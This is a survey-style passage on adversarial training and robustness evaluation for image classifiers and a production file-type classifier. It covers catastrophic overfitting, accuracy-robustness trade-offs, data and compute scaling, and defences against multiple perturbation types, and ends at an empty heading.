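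AutoAttack is the same for every defence, which makes results comparable, but it can miss weaknesses specific to one defence. An adaptive evaluation uses an attack written for that defence, as Athalye and colleagues did when they left out the rounding step. A defence that does anything unusual to its inputs or gradients needs both kinds of test.

A single AutoAttack score also doesn't show how many more errors a better search would find, and it applies to only one budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, addressed both problems with attacks that look for the smallest change that causes an error. If the smallest changes for four images are 2, 5, 9 and 12, one search shows that robust accuracy is 75% at a budget of 4, 50% at 8 and 25% at 10. The researchers combined several such attacks, used each attack's results on 17 defended classifiers to decide how much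 computation to give it, and then tested the combination on 13 others.

At the standard L2 budgets, the combination was at least as strong as AutoAttack on all 13 classifiers, and robust accuracy was 1.5 percentage points lower on average. For one ImageNet classifier, robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under the L∞ norm, which most of this literature uses, AutoAttack was slightly stronger, by 0.2 points on average. This suggests that published AutoAttack figures for L∞ are close to the best that current attacks can do, and that L2 figures are somewhat too high.

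When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking, so the most robust network at the standard budget may not be the most robust at another. Their method uses only attacks that follow gradients, and they warn that it does not properly test defences that hide gradients.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Each PGD step needs another pass through the network, so researchers kept trying to make single-step training work. In 2020, Eric Wong and colleagues reported that FGSM could give about as much robustness as PGD if each attack started from a random point, the step size was suitable, and training stopped early. This method, called FGSM-RS, takes less than half as long as training with PGD, but it can lead to catastrophic overfitting. When this happens, accuracy under PGD drops to almost zero within a few passes through the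 training data, and sometimes within one, while accuracy under FGSM rises.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* by training a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16, twice the usual. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly when the network was most robust and at the end of training, with and without three remedies.

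| Training | Clean | FGSM | 10-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-RS, most robust point | 54.7 | 34.3 | 26.0 | 12.6 |
| FGSM-RS, end | 80.8 | 76.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| With a penalty on patterns shared by a class, end | 73.3 | 44.2 | 34.0 | 14.8 |
| With fine-tuning on clean images after a collapse, end | 73.8 | 44.5 | 34.4 | 15.1 |
| With a penalty on outlying weights, end | 74.8 | 46.8 | 36.2 | 15.7 |

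Somebody who checked only clean accuracy and accuracy under FGSM would take the collapsed network for the best of the five.

### A backdoor that training creates

Zhao and colleagues explain the collapse as follows:

1. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its change to the image, so the change can carry information about that label.
2. The network develops a second pathway. Some of its weights still recognise the object in the picture, while others respond to the change itself.
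3. The second pathway comes to dominate the gradient with respect to the pixels. The next attack follows this gradient, and so produces changes that the pathway can recognise.
4. The pathway supplies the correct label and the training loss falls, although the part of the network that recognises objects has become no more resistant. PGD arrives at different changes, which the second pathway does not recognise, and the network fails.

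The change acts like a backdoor trigger, except that nobody planted it and it leads to the correct label. Zhao and colleagues think catastrophic overfitting is closer to what happens with "unlearnable" data, where someone adds faint patterns to every training image so that a network learns the patterns and then fails on ordinary pictures. They classify catastrophic overfitting as a weak form of this failure because the network still recognises most ordinary pictures.

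If the change reveals the label, a network could classify attacked images more accurately than clean ones, and some networks have done this. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, Zhao's collapsed ResNet-18 classified 47.4% of FGSM images correctly but only 39.4% of clean ones. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) reports a wider gap on CIFAR-10, where an FGSM-trained network classified 94.2% of FGSM images and 75.4% of clean images correctly, but had zero accuracy under a stronger attack.

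Zhao's group tested directly for a trigger by keeping a running average of the FGSM changes for each class and adding a penalty that pushed new changes away from their class average. If the network was relying on a pattern common to the class, the penalty should have removed that pattern. Training stayed stable (third row of the table). This is the best evidence for their account, but it isn't conclusive, because penalties unrelated to class patterns can also prevent the collapse. Extracting the patterns and using them to cause a collapse on purpose would be a stronger test, but the group leaves that for future work.

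Two of their other measurements fit this explanation less well. After the collapse, the changes for different classes overlapped almost completely, which is odd if they reveal the class. The researchers reply that the trigger is only a small part of each change. They also found that changes within a class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, where no collapse occurs. If the changes within a class shared a trigger under FGSM training, one would expect them to be more alike.

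### Repairing the collapse

If the failure resembles a backdoor, methods for removing backdoors might help. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned collapsed networks on clean images for one pass through the data. Updating all the weights restored robustness, whether or not they reset the early layers first. Updating only the early layers did not restore it. The three runs with full fine-tuning were still robust when training ended, but Zhao and colleagues warn that the benefit is short-lived because the collapse tends to return. Fine-tuning moves the weights out of a bad state, but single-step training can then push them back.

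Their more lasting remedy came from looking at the weights. Collapsed networks had a few weights far from the average size in their layer. The new penalty multiplies each weight's distance from that average by roughly

exp( distance ÷ average size − 10 )

At 5 times the average size, the multiplier is 0.007, so the penalty hardly affects the weight. At 10 times it is 1, and at 12 times it is 7.4. All three runs stayed stable to the end. An ordinary penalty on large weights did not prevent the collapse, and clipping outliers to a limit helped only sometimes.

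The penalty also worked on unlearnable data, which supports the idea that the two problems are related. With added patterns of size 4, it raised clean accuracy from 17.5% to 86.7%, about as much as adversarial training did. At size 8, accuracy reached only 46.6% with the penalty, compared with 86.3% with adversarial training. Zhao and colleagues found that strong patterns can take over without producing outlying weights, so outlying weights are probably a symptom of weak triggers in particular.

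### Other explanations

Earlier explanations focused on the attack. In 2020, Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion pointed to gradient misalignment, in which the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point nearby start to point in different directions, so one long step ends up in the wrong place. They added a penalty to keep the two aligned. It works at a budget of 8, but in Zhao's experiments at 16 the network still collapsed in all three runs. Misalignment is better at describing how the attack fails than at explaining why training causes the failure. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) reports that a collapsed network has almost completely forgotten the features that several classes share, though this could be a result of the collapse. The remedies are just as varied, and *SORA* (2026) describes methods that add randomness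 to the attack, penalise abnormal adversarial examples or adapt the step size during training.

Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, investigated why training does not correct the problem. Pan trained a network with plain FGSM at a budget of 8 and saved its weights and their running average every 100 batches. Between two of these saves, accuracy under PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. A network using the averaged weights kept an accuracy of 44–46% under PGD throughout.

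Pan then tested weights along a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level, but the model lost about 70% of its robustness. Because the loss changes so little along this line, training does little to prevent the collapse, and random variation between batches can move the weights there.

In both accounts, the network ends up masking its gradients. Pan's collapsed network had a robust accuracy of 86% against a three-step PGD attack, but a ten-step attack broke it. The accounts differ on whether the collapse lowers the training loss. A trigger that reveals the label should lower it, but Pan found no improvement. The experiments used different budgets, and Pan's training used softened labels, which keep the loss well above zero and make relative changes look small. The disagreement may therefore be smaller than it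 appears, but nobody has yet tested both accounts on the same network.

Pan's remedy is to replace the weights with their running average whenever accuracy under PGD on a small validation set falls more than 8 points below its best value. Combined with a new single-step method, this gave 50.5% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, matching PGD training with averaged weights in about half the time. None of four runs collapsed with these resets, compared with two of four without them, but Pan calculates that zero in four is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to 53%. On one run, raising the threshold from 8 to 10 points cut final accuracy from 50.6% to 7.9%, because the later reset used an average that had already absorbed too much of the drift. Resets could not rescue plain FGSM training.

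### Raising the loss without causing an error

PGD avoids most of these failures but shares one weakness with FGSM. Both try to raise the loss, and Robey and colleagues point out that a higher loss does not necessarily mean an error. Robey's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2024), develops the same argument.

When a network misclassifies an image, it gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so the loss is at least 0.69. Training that pushes the loss on that image below 0.69 must therefore remove the error. The loss is an upper bound on the error, up to a constant factor, which makes it a sensible quantity for the defender to minimise. It is less suitable for the attacker to maximise, because an upper bound on the error can rise without the error rising.

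Suppose there are ten classes and the attacker can choose between two changes. Change A makes the network spread its probability almost evenly, with 0.11 on the correct class, 0.09 on one wrong class, and 0.10 on each of the other eight. Change B puts 0.49 on the correct class and 0.51 on one wrong class. The loss is 2.21 for A and 0.71 for B, so an attacker who maximises the loss picks A, which the network still classifies correctly, over B, which it would have misclassified.

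Robey and colleagues instead have the attacker maximise the margin, which is the score of a wrong class minus the score of the correct one. Using the probabilities as scores, the best margin is −0.01 for A and +0.02 for B, so the attacker now picks B. A positive margin always means an error. The attack runs once for each wrong class and keeps the result with the largest margin, while the defender still minimises the ordinary loss. On nine leading CIFAR-10 classifiers, this attack came within 0.2 percentage points of AutoAttack with far fewer steps. The close agreement may be partly because AutoAttack already includes an attack based on differences between scores.

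The new attack improved training less than the argument might suggest. Robey and colleagues call ordinary adversarial training "ineffective" in principle, but at its most robust point their PGD-trained network scored 44.4% under a strong attack, compared with 44.3% for the network trained with the new attack. So in practice, changes that raise the loss usually seem to bring the network close to an error too. A difference appeared only with further training, by the end of which the PGD-trained network had fallen to 42.6% and the other to 44.1%. Robey and colleagues attribute the decline, known as robust overfitting, to the mismatch between loss and error.

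## What robustness costs in accuracy, data and computation

Even with a strong inner attack, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy and leaves many attacked images misclassified. Researchers disagree about how much of this loss is unavoidable.

### A task in which accuracy and robustness conflict

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. Each input has one strong feature, which equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise, and many weak features, each normally distributed with mean ηy, for a small positive η, and variance 1.

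With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.02, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 50.8% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has the same mean, 0.02y, but a standard deviation of 1/√10,000 = 0.01, so its mean lies two standard deviations on the correct side of zero. A classifier that uses the sign of the average is right 97.7% of the time, more often than one that uses the strong feature.

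An attacker with an L∞ budget of 0.04 can shift every weak feature by 0.04 away from the label. The average now has a mean of −0.02y, two standard deviations on the wrong side, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. The same attacker can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.96, so a classifier that uses nothing else keeps its 95%. The most accurate classifier for clean inputs combines all the features, and it is nearly as fragile as the average:

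| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, budget 0.04 |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the weak features | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| Best combination for clean inputs | 99.2% | 9.8% |
| Strong feature alone | 95.0% | 95.0% |

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean error δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ under this attack. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy, for example, can have at most 19% robust accuracy.

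If the strong feature is right and the attacker reverses the weak ones, the result looks exactly like a clean input whose strong feature is wrong. The two inputs have opposite labels, so any answer is right for one and wrong for the other. The strong feature is right 19 times as often as it is wrong, so each point of clean accuracy that a classifier gives up can gain it at most 19 points of robust accuracy. More training data would not remove this tradeoff, because it comes from the task itself.

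### Whether real images have the same conflict

In this task the classes overlap, because bell curves have no end and the strong feature is sometimes wrong. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that the classes in common image datasets are separated. For each training image, they measured the L∞ distance to the nearest image of any other class. The closest pair in CIFAR-10 was about 54 apart on the 0–255 pixel scale, while the usual perturbation budget is 8. Of the four datasets they checked, SVHN, which contains photographed house numbers, had the smallest separation relative to its budget, at about three times the budget after they excluded three duplicate or noisy images out of 73,257.

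If classes are this far apart, a perfectly robust and accurate classifier exists. It measures the distance from an input to the nearest member of each class and picks the closest class. An attacker with a budget of 8 can move a cat picture at most 8 from the nearest cat picture, which leaves it at least 54 − 8 = 46 from every other class.

Building this classifier requires every possible member of each class, but the training set contains only some of them. Measured pixel by pixel, a new photograph of a cat may well be closer to a dog in the training set than to any cat in it. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the proof therefore shows that a good classifier exists but not how to learn it.

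They blame the trade-off on training methods that generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 99.8% of clean training images correctly but only 83.5% of clean test images. To narrow this gap, they added dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. On SVHN, this raised the clean accuracy of adversarial training from 91.7% to 93.1% and its robust accuracy from 54.2% to 57.9%. On CIFAR-10, it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points, but robust accuracy fell slightly. Dropout helped TRADES more on this dataset, raising its robust accuracy from 48.6% to 52.3% and leaving its clean accuracy almost unchanged at 84.7%. An ordinarily trained network reached 93.8%, so most of the loss in clean accuracy remained.

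The two results are compatible. Tsipras and colleagues proved that accuracy and robustness can conflict, and Yang and colleagues gave good evidence that overlapping classes do not force a conflict in these datasets. Neither result establishes what a network can learn from 50,000 photographs.

Later methods try to reduce the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy on attacked ones by changing how training combines the two goals. Some weaken the attack used in training, with fewer steps or a smaller budget, and others add data or adjust only certain layers. In *Generalist++*, Wang, Mo and colleagues (2025) train two copies of a network, one on clean images and one on attacked images. The weights of a third network are a running average of the two copies' weights, and training periodically resets both copies to that average. Each copy can then use training settings suited to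 its own goal. Wang and colleagues report a better balance than earlier methods, though they say their method alleviates the trade-off rather than removing it. *Robust Alignment* (2026) also tries to reconcile the two kinds of accuracy.

### Why robustness needs more data

Even where a robust classifier exists, finding it may take far more examples than finding an accurate one. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* for two classes of normally distributed points with opposite means.

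In a simple two-class problem, each input has 10,000 values. The mean of each value is either +1 or −1 in one class and has the opposite sign in the other, and the noise in each value has a standard deviation of 5. A single training example, multiplied by its label, makes a good set of weights. The score of a new clean input averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so it has the right sign more than 99.9% of the time. The weights are mostly noise, but this noise largely cancels out on clean inputs.

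The noise in the weights does not cancel out under attack, because the attacker can lower the score by ε times the L1 norm of the weights, and the noise raises that norm to about 40,700. An attacker who can change each value by 0.5 can take 20,300 off a score of 10,000, so the classifier is almost always wrong. Averaging 25 training examples reduces the noise in the weights from 5 to 1 and the L1 norm to about 11,700. The attacker can then take off only 5,800, so the classifier is almost always right.

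Schmidt and colleagues found that the number of examples needed for robustness grows in proportion to ε²√d, where ε is the attack's budget and d is the number of values in the input. With 100 times as many values and the same budget, a robust classifier needs about ten times as many examples. They proved that no learning algorithm can succeed with far fewer. They chose the amount of noise so that one example is always enough for clean accuracy.

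The need for extra data depends on the kind of input. In a second model, every value is +1 or −1, like an image in black and white. A classifier can round each value to the nearer of the two, which undoes any change smaller than 1, so one example is again enough. This helps explain why MNIST is much easier than CIFAR-10, and why the network from Mądry's group learned to compare MNIST pixels with thresholds. When Schmidt and colleagues built such thresholds into a network, it needed much less data to become robust on MNIST, but they saw no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

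Their experiments on real images fit the theory. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 produced a network that resisted attacks on almost all its training images but on only 47% of test images. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 images, clean accuracy stopped improving long before robust accuracy did.

### Robust overfitting

When a network has learned its training images this thoroughly, further training can make it worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust accuracy on test images peaked shortly after the first reduction in the size of the weight updates. It then declined, even as the network kept improving against attacks on its training images. Researchers had usually trained robust networks for as long as possible, because long training rarely does ordinary networks much harm. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD with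 an L∞ limit.

| Dataset | Budget | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

Unlike catastrophic overfitting, this decline is gradual and also affects training with PGD. The remedy is early stopping, which means keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training had a 43.2% error rate under attack on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% reported for TRADES. TRADES also depended on early stopping, and its error rose to 50.6% when Rice and colleagues ran the training to the end.

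Much of the apparent progress since 2017 had therefore come from stopping training at a good moment. The comparison slightly overstates how well all the methods perform, because Rice and colleagues used the test images to pick the best moment.

They also tried penalties on large weights, covering part of each training image, and blending pairs of images. None of these beat early stopping on its own. Only adding unlabelled images sometimes gave a more robust network, although the results varied widely from one pass through the data to the next. This suggests that a shortage of data is part of the cause. It is probably not the whole cause, because Robey and colleagues almost eliminated the decline on the same data by having the inner attack maximise the margin.

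### Images unlike the training data

Adversarial training flattens the loss around the training images, so its protection may be weaker elsewhere. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *The Limitations of Adversarial Training and the Blind-Spot Attack*, tested this by measuring how far each test image lay from its five nearest training images, using a network's internal activations rather than pixels. Attacks on adversarially trained networks succeeded more often on test images farther from the training images.

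The same pattern appeared across datasets. Of the three datasets tested, Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothes, had the test images that most closely resembled its training images. Attacks succeeded on only 6.4% of the Fashion-MNIST images the network had classified correctly, compared with 9.7% for MNIST and 37.9% for CIFAR-10. Clean accuracy was about the same on Fashion-MNIST (86.1%) and CIFAR-10 (87.0%), so it did not explain the difference between them.

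Zhang and colleagues then looked for "blind spots", images that a network classifies correctly but that remain vulnerable to attack. They made some from MNIST digits, whose pixel values ran from −0.5 to 0.5, by multiplying every pixel by α to lower the contrast and adding β to brighten the image. People can still read the adjusted digits easily, and the adversarially trained network from Mądry's group still classified them correctly. The researchers then attacked these images with the budget of 0.3 used in training. Because lower contrast makes the same budget relatively larger, they also report a stricter test with a budget of 0.3α.

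| α | β | Clean accuracy | Attack success, budget 0.3 | Attack success, budget 0.3α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 98.2% | 9.7% | 9.7% |
| 0.9 | 0 | 98.3% | 75.2% | 15.2% |
| 0.8 | 0 | 98.4% | 94.9% | 52.3% |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 98.5% | 99.6% | 95.5% |

In the second row, most of the effect of a small loss of contrast disappears under the stricter test, which is why that test matters. With a larger adjustment, the protection is almost gone on either test, and this drop does not show up in clean accuracy.

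Zhang and colleagues explain the result by distance from the training data, but by their own measure the adjusted images were hardly further away than the originals. Another possible explanation is the thresholds that such networks learn on MNIST. A pure black background may stay below a threshold when an attacker brightens it by 0.3, while a dark grey one crosses it. The network's defence would then depend on the exact shade of the background. Under either explanation, robust accuracy measured on one test set may not hold for images taken in slightly different conditions.

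The researchers acknowledge that this attack goes beyond the usual threat model, because it treats the adjusted picture as a new starting point. But pictures from real cameras also vary in contrast and brightness. Defences with a mathematical guarantee for the training images had similar weaknesses.

### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

With very little data, adversarial training can make a network less robust to the attack used in training. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, found this for what they call directed attacks, which remove information about the object. In one experiment, the attacker covered a two-by-two-pixel patch in each CIFAR-10 image. When the training set was small, adversarially trained networks made more errors under this attack than ordinary ones, but with enough images, adversarial training helped.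 The researchers found the same problem with small sets of bird pictures when the attacker blurred the bird or changed the lighting on it.

They proved that it must happen in a simple linear case. Each input has 1,000 values. The first is +6 or −6, depending on the label, and the rest are random noise with variance 1. The attacker can change only the first value, by up to 4.5, which is never enough to flip its sign. A classifier that used only this value would be perfectly robust.

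With only 50 training examples, however, the noise alone can separate the two classes, because some combination of 999 random values will happen to match the labels. Ordinary training weights the first value and the noise in a ratio of about 6 to 4.5. In adversarial training, the attacker reduces the first value to 1.5, so the ratio becomes 1.5 to 4.5. The classifier therefore relies more on the noise, which is useless on new inputs. By the formula that Clarysse and colleagues derived, its error under attack rises from about 2% to about 31%.

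As in the earlier hand-worked example, adversarial training moves weight away from the attacked value, but here the weight goes to chance patterns in the training set. The proof also covers attackers who may change any value within a small L1 limit, since their best choice is still to change only the first value, by the full amount allowed.

Adversarial training on a small dataset is not always harmful. Tsipras and colleagues found that training against small L2 changes raised clean accuracy when they had few MNIST images, and lowered it only as the training set grew. They suggest that the attacked images act as useful extra data when there are few images. The type of attack probably explains why results differ, because a faint change spread over the whole picture removes much less information about a digit than a patch that covers part of it.

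### How far more data and computation can go

If a shortage of data is a large part of the problem, generated images are an obvious remedy. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, measured how much they help on CIFAR-10. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million weights on sets of 5 million to 100 million generated images, then fitted a formula to the loss, which combined clean and attacked performance:

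L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but E does not. B and E depend on how closely the generated images resemble real ones. When the images were poor, it was better to use extra computation mostly for a larger network, but when they are good, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate.

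The formula showed that earlier work had used computation inefficiently, and Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best result with 20% less computation. Their largest run used more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations and 300 million generated images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The resulting model reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack at a budget of 8, three points above the previous best.

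The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited images of perfect quality. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. An extrapolation across nine orders of magnitude could easily be wrong by a large factor, and a better training method would change the estimate. But it suggests that scaling up the 2024 method alone will not solve the problem.

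Bartoldson and colleagues explain this ceiling with a small study in which they showed people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that people would also score only about 90% on attacked images, because in the other 10% or so the picture no longer fits its original label. People no longer recognized one altered horse as a horse, for example, but the standard test still counts "horse" as the only correct answer. A network that classified images exactly as people do would therefore lose about ten points.

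This weakens the argument from well-separated classes. Yang and colleagues found that no two CIFAR-10 images of different classes were closer than 54, but a change of 8 is sometimes enough to make a person see something else. The boundary people draw between classes can therefore run close to an image even when no image of another class is nearby. Bartoldson and colleagues conclude that the test should allow only changes that leave the label valid. That would raise the ceiling on accuracy, but it would not account for most of the gap between 74% and 100%.

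### The cost of computing the attacks

Generating attacks also makes each training step slower. An ordinary step needs one forward pass through the network to compute the loss and one backward pass to compute the gradient. Each PGD step adds another forward and backward pass, so training with k PGD steps takes roughly k + 1 times as much computation, or eight times as much for the seven steps that Mądry's group used.

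The true figure is a little lower. The attack needs slopes for the pixels but not for the weights, which saves about half of each backward pass. If a forward pass costs 1 unit and a full backward pass costs 2, the factor is

(3 + 2k) / 3

Adversarial training takes an estimated 5.7 times as much computation as ordinary training with a seven-step attack, 7.7 times with a ten-step attack, and 1.7 times with a single-step attack such as FGSM. Bartoldson and colleagues put the figure for ten steps at nine times, probably because they used TRADES, which also has to process the unaltered images.

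The extra computation is needed only during training. A robust network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same size, although the most robust networks tend to be large.

### A test on Gmail's file classifier

Most of these results come from small images, and few public reports cover adversarial training on a system in real use. One is *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025), which studies Magika, a neural network that Google uses to identify file types. Gmail uses Magika's output to choose which malware scanner should check an attachment, so an attacker who disguises a PDF as another type of file may avoid the scanner designed for PDFs. Google had published the weights that Gmail used. With access to them, the researchers could fool Magika in 90% of cases by changing only 13 bytes, while keeping the files working.

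They then tried adversarial training, limiting the number of bytes the training attack could change. Without adversarial training, the network identified 99% of unaltered files correctly. Accuracy on these files fell to 97% when the training attack could change 10 bytes, and below 90% when it could change 15. Nearly every attack succeeded once the attacker changed more bytes than the training attack had.

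This was a weaker form of adversarial training than the one Mądry's group used. The inner attack targeted the public version of Magika rather than the private network being trained, so the altered files did not adapt as that network learned. The results are for this weaker version, and attacking the network in training might give a different balance of accuracy and protection.

Nasr and colleagues decided not to pursue adversarial training, because even a small drop in accuracy would affect millions of users and an attacker could train substitute networks in the same way. Yang and colleagues had warned in 2020 that designers might make this choice, since nearly all the inputs a real system receives are ordinary. Gmail instead adopted a defence that scrambles each file's bytes with a secret key before the network reads them. Against this defence, an attacker who trained many substitute networks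 had to change 50 bytes to succeed 20% of the time. The scrambling has little effect on clean accuracy, but it protects only while the key and the weights stay secret.

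## Perturbations of other kinds and in combination

Adversarial training lowers the worst loss over one set of perturbations, so there is no reason to expect it to protect against perturbations outside that set. An attacker may exceed the budget, as in the attacks on Magika, or make another kind of change, such as a rotation or a colour shift.

Training at a larger budget is only a partial answer, because it lowers accuracy under smaller changes. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at several L∞ budgets and tested each network at all of them. The network trained at a budget of 2 classified 79.3% of images correctly at that budget but only 28.7% at 8. Training at 8 raised accuracy at 8 to 43.1%, but lowered accuracy at 2 to 75.8% and clean accuracy from 91.1% to 84.1%. Hou and Liu propose a network that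 takes the budget as an extra input and adjusts its features accordingly. At budgets of 1, 2, 4 and 8, it slightly outperformed the network trained for that budget. However, it has to be given the budget, which a defender seldom knows. Hou and Liu report that the network also copes with a wrong value, but their method handles only the size of a change, not its kind.

### Mutually exclusive perturbations

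Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that robustness to one kind of perturbation can rule out robustness to another. They used a task from Tsipras and colleagues with one strong feature and 10,000 weak ones. In this task, an L∞ perturbation of size 0.04 reverses the average of the weak features but hardly affects the strong one.

An L1 budget of 2 has the opposite effect. It is just enough to flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but spreading it over the 10,000 weak features moves their average by only 2/10,000 = 0.0002, which is negligible beside its mean of 0.02.

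| Classifier | Accuracy, L∞ budget 0.04 | Accuracy, L1 budget 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong feature alone | 95.0% | 0.0% | 47.5% |
| Average of the weak features | 2.3% | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Same answer for every input | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

No classifier can average above 50% accuracy across the two attacks. An L∞ attacker can take an input labelled +1 and lower every weak feature by 0.04. The strong feature is still usually close to +1, but the weak features look as they would for the label −1. An L1 attacker can produce essentially the same mixture by taking an input labelled −1 and flipping its strong feature. Because the labels are opposite, a classifier loses as much accuracy against one attack as it gains against the other. Tramèr and Boneh call such pairs mutually exclusive perturbations.

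They found nearly the same conflict between L∞ changes and small rotations or shifts. If the features lie on a grid, shifting the picture by up to three pixels in each direction can move the strong feature to any of 49 positions. A classifier can ignore all 49 positions and rely on the weak features elsewhere, but an L∞ attacker can reverse those weak features. The average error is at least one half minus a term that shrinks as the number of positions grows.

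Tramèr and Boneh acknowledge that the task is far simpler than classifying real images, so the proof shows that such conflicts can exist but not that they occur in photographs.

### Training on several sets at once

Tramèr and Boneh tried two ways of extending adversarial training to several perturbation sets, both of which run one inner attack for each set. The average strategy trains on all the resulting images, and the maximum strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. If an L∞ attack on a picture gives a loss of 0.5 and an L1 attack gives 2.0, the average strategy lowers their mean, 1.25, while the maximum strategy lowers only the 2.0. The computation for either strategy grows in proportion to the number of attacks.

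They also needed a faster L1 attack. When the slopes for three pixels are (0.2, −0.7, 0.01), the steepest L∞ step changes all three, but the steepest L1 step changes only the second. Altering a large image one pixel at a time is slow, so at each step their attack changes a chosen percentage of the pixels, those with the steepest slopes, and then projects the result back into the L1 set.

The table shows their results on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who, for each image, picks the more damaging of two kinds of change. On the 0–255 scale, the L∞ budget was 4 and the L1 budget was 2,000. The spatial attack could rotate the image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by up to three pixels.

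| Training | L∞ or L1 | L∞ or spatial |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, average strategy | 59.4% | 65.2% |
| Both, maximum strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a conflict | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row gives the lower of the two accuracies when each network faces the attack it was trained for, which is the most that one network could reach if it matched both. The network trained on both kinds fell about five points short of that, a much smaller gap than the toy task would suggest.

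Some of that loss may come from the training method rather than a true conflict. Rotating a CIFAR-10 image leaves black corners, so a simple rule could send images with black corners to the network trained on rotations and all others to the network trained on L∞ changes. This would give an average accuracy of about 77% across the two attacks. The average strategy, which directly optimizes average accuracy, reached 73.0%. The networks trained on two attacks also reached 100% accuracy on their training images, so a shortage of data may again contribute.

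On MNIST, the results were much worse. Separate networks resisted L∞, L2 and L1 attacks well, but a network trained on all three classified only about half the attacked images correctly. This was partly due to gradient masking. Networks learn to threshold pixel values from L∞ training on MNIST. An L1 or L2 attacker can brighten a few dark pixels enough to cross these thresholds, but the gradient below a threshold is zero, so PGD can't detect that this would help. Attacks that don't use gradients found the weakness.

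The earlier cases of masking came from single-step attacks, while this one arose under strong, many-step attacks. The network trained only on L∞ changes had a lower loss against gradient-based L1 and L2 attacks than the networks trained on those attacks, even though only the latter had real protection against them. Choosing a network by its training loss would therefore have favoured the L∞-trained network.

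Later methods combine the attacks more closely. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* introduces multi steepest descent, a single attack that tries an L∞, an L2 and an L1 step from the current image. It projects each result into the set allowed for that norm and continues from the one with the highest loss. *RAMP* (Jiang and Singh, 2024) trains the network to give similar scores to images altered under different norms. In 2026, Jin and colleagues added their penalty on correlated weights to RAMP and compared several approaches on CIFAR-10. The table gives union accuracy, the share of images that a network classifies correctly under all three attacks. The L∞ budgets are on the 0–255 scale, while the L2 and L1 budgets assume pixel values from 0 to 1.

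| Training | L∞ 2, L2 0.5, L1 12 | L∞ 8, L2 1.5, L1 12 |
|---|---|---|
| One norm at a time, chosen by error rate | 55.4% | 25.5% |
| Tramèr and Boneh | 56.4% | 35.6% |
| *RAMP* | 59.1% | 37.1% |
| *RAMP* with the penalty on correlated weights | 59.9% | 37.5% |

The smaller budgets are easier than they look. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so an L∞ change of 2/255 has an L2 norm of at most (2/255) × √3,072 = 0.43. The L2 set therefore already contains every such change, which leaves the attacker only two kinds of change to choose from. At the larger budgets, the best method in 2026 was only about two points ahead of the 2019 method.

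### Attacks left out of training

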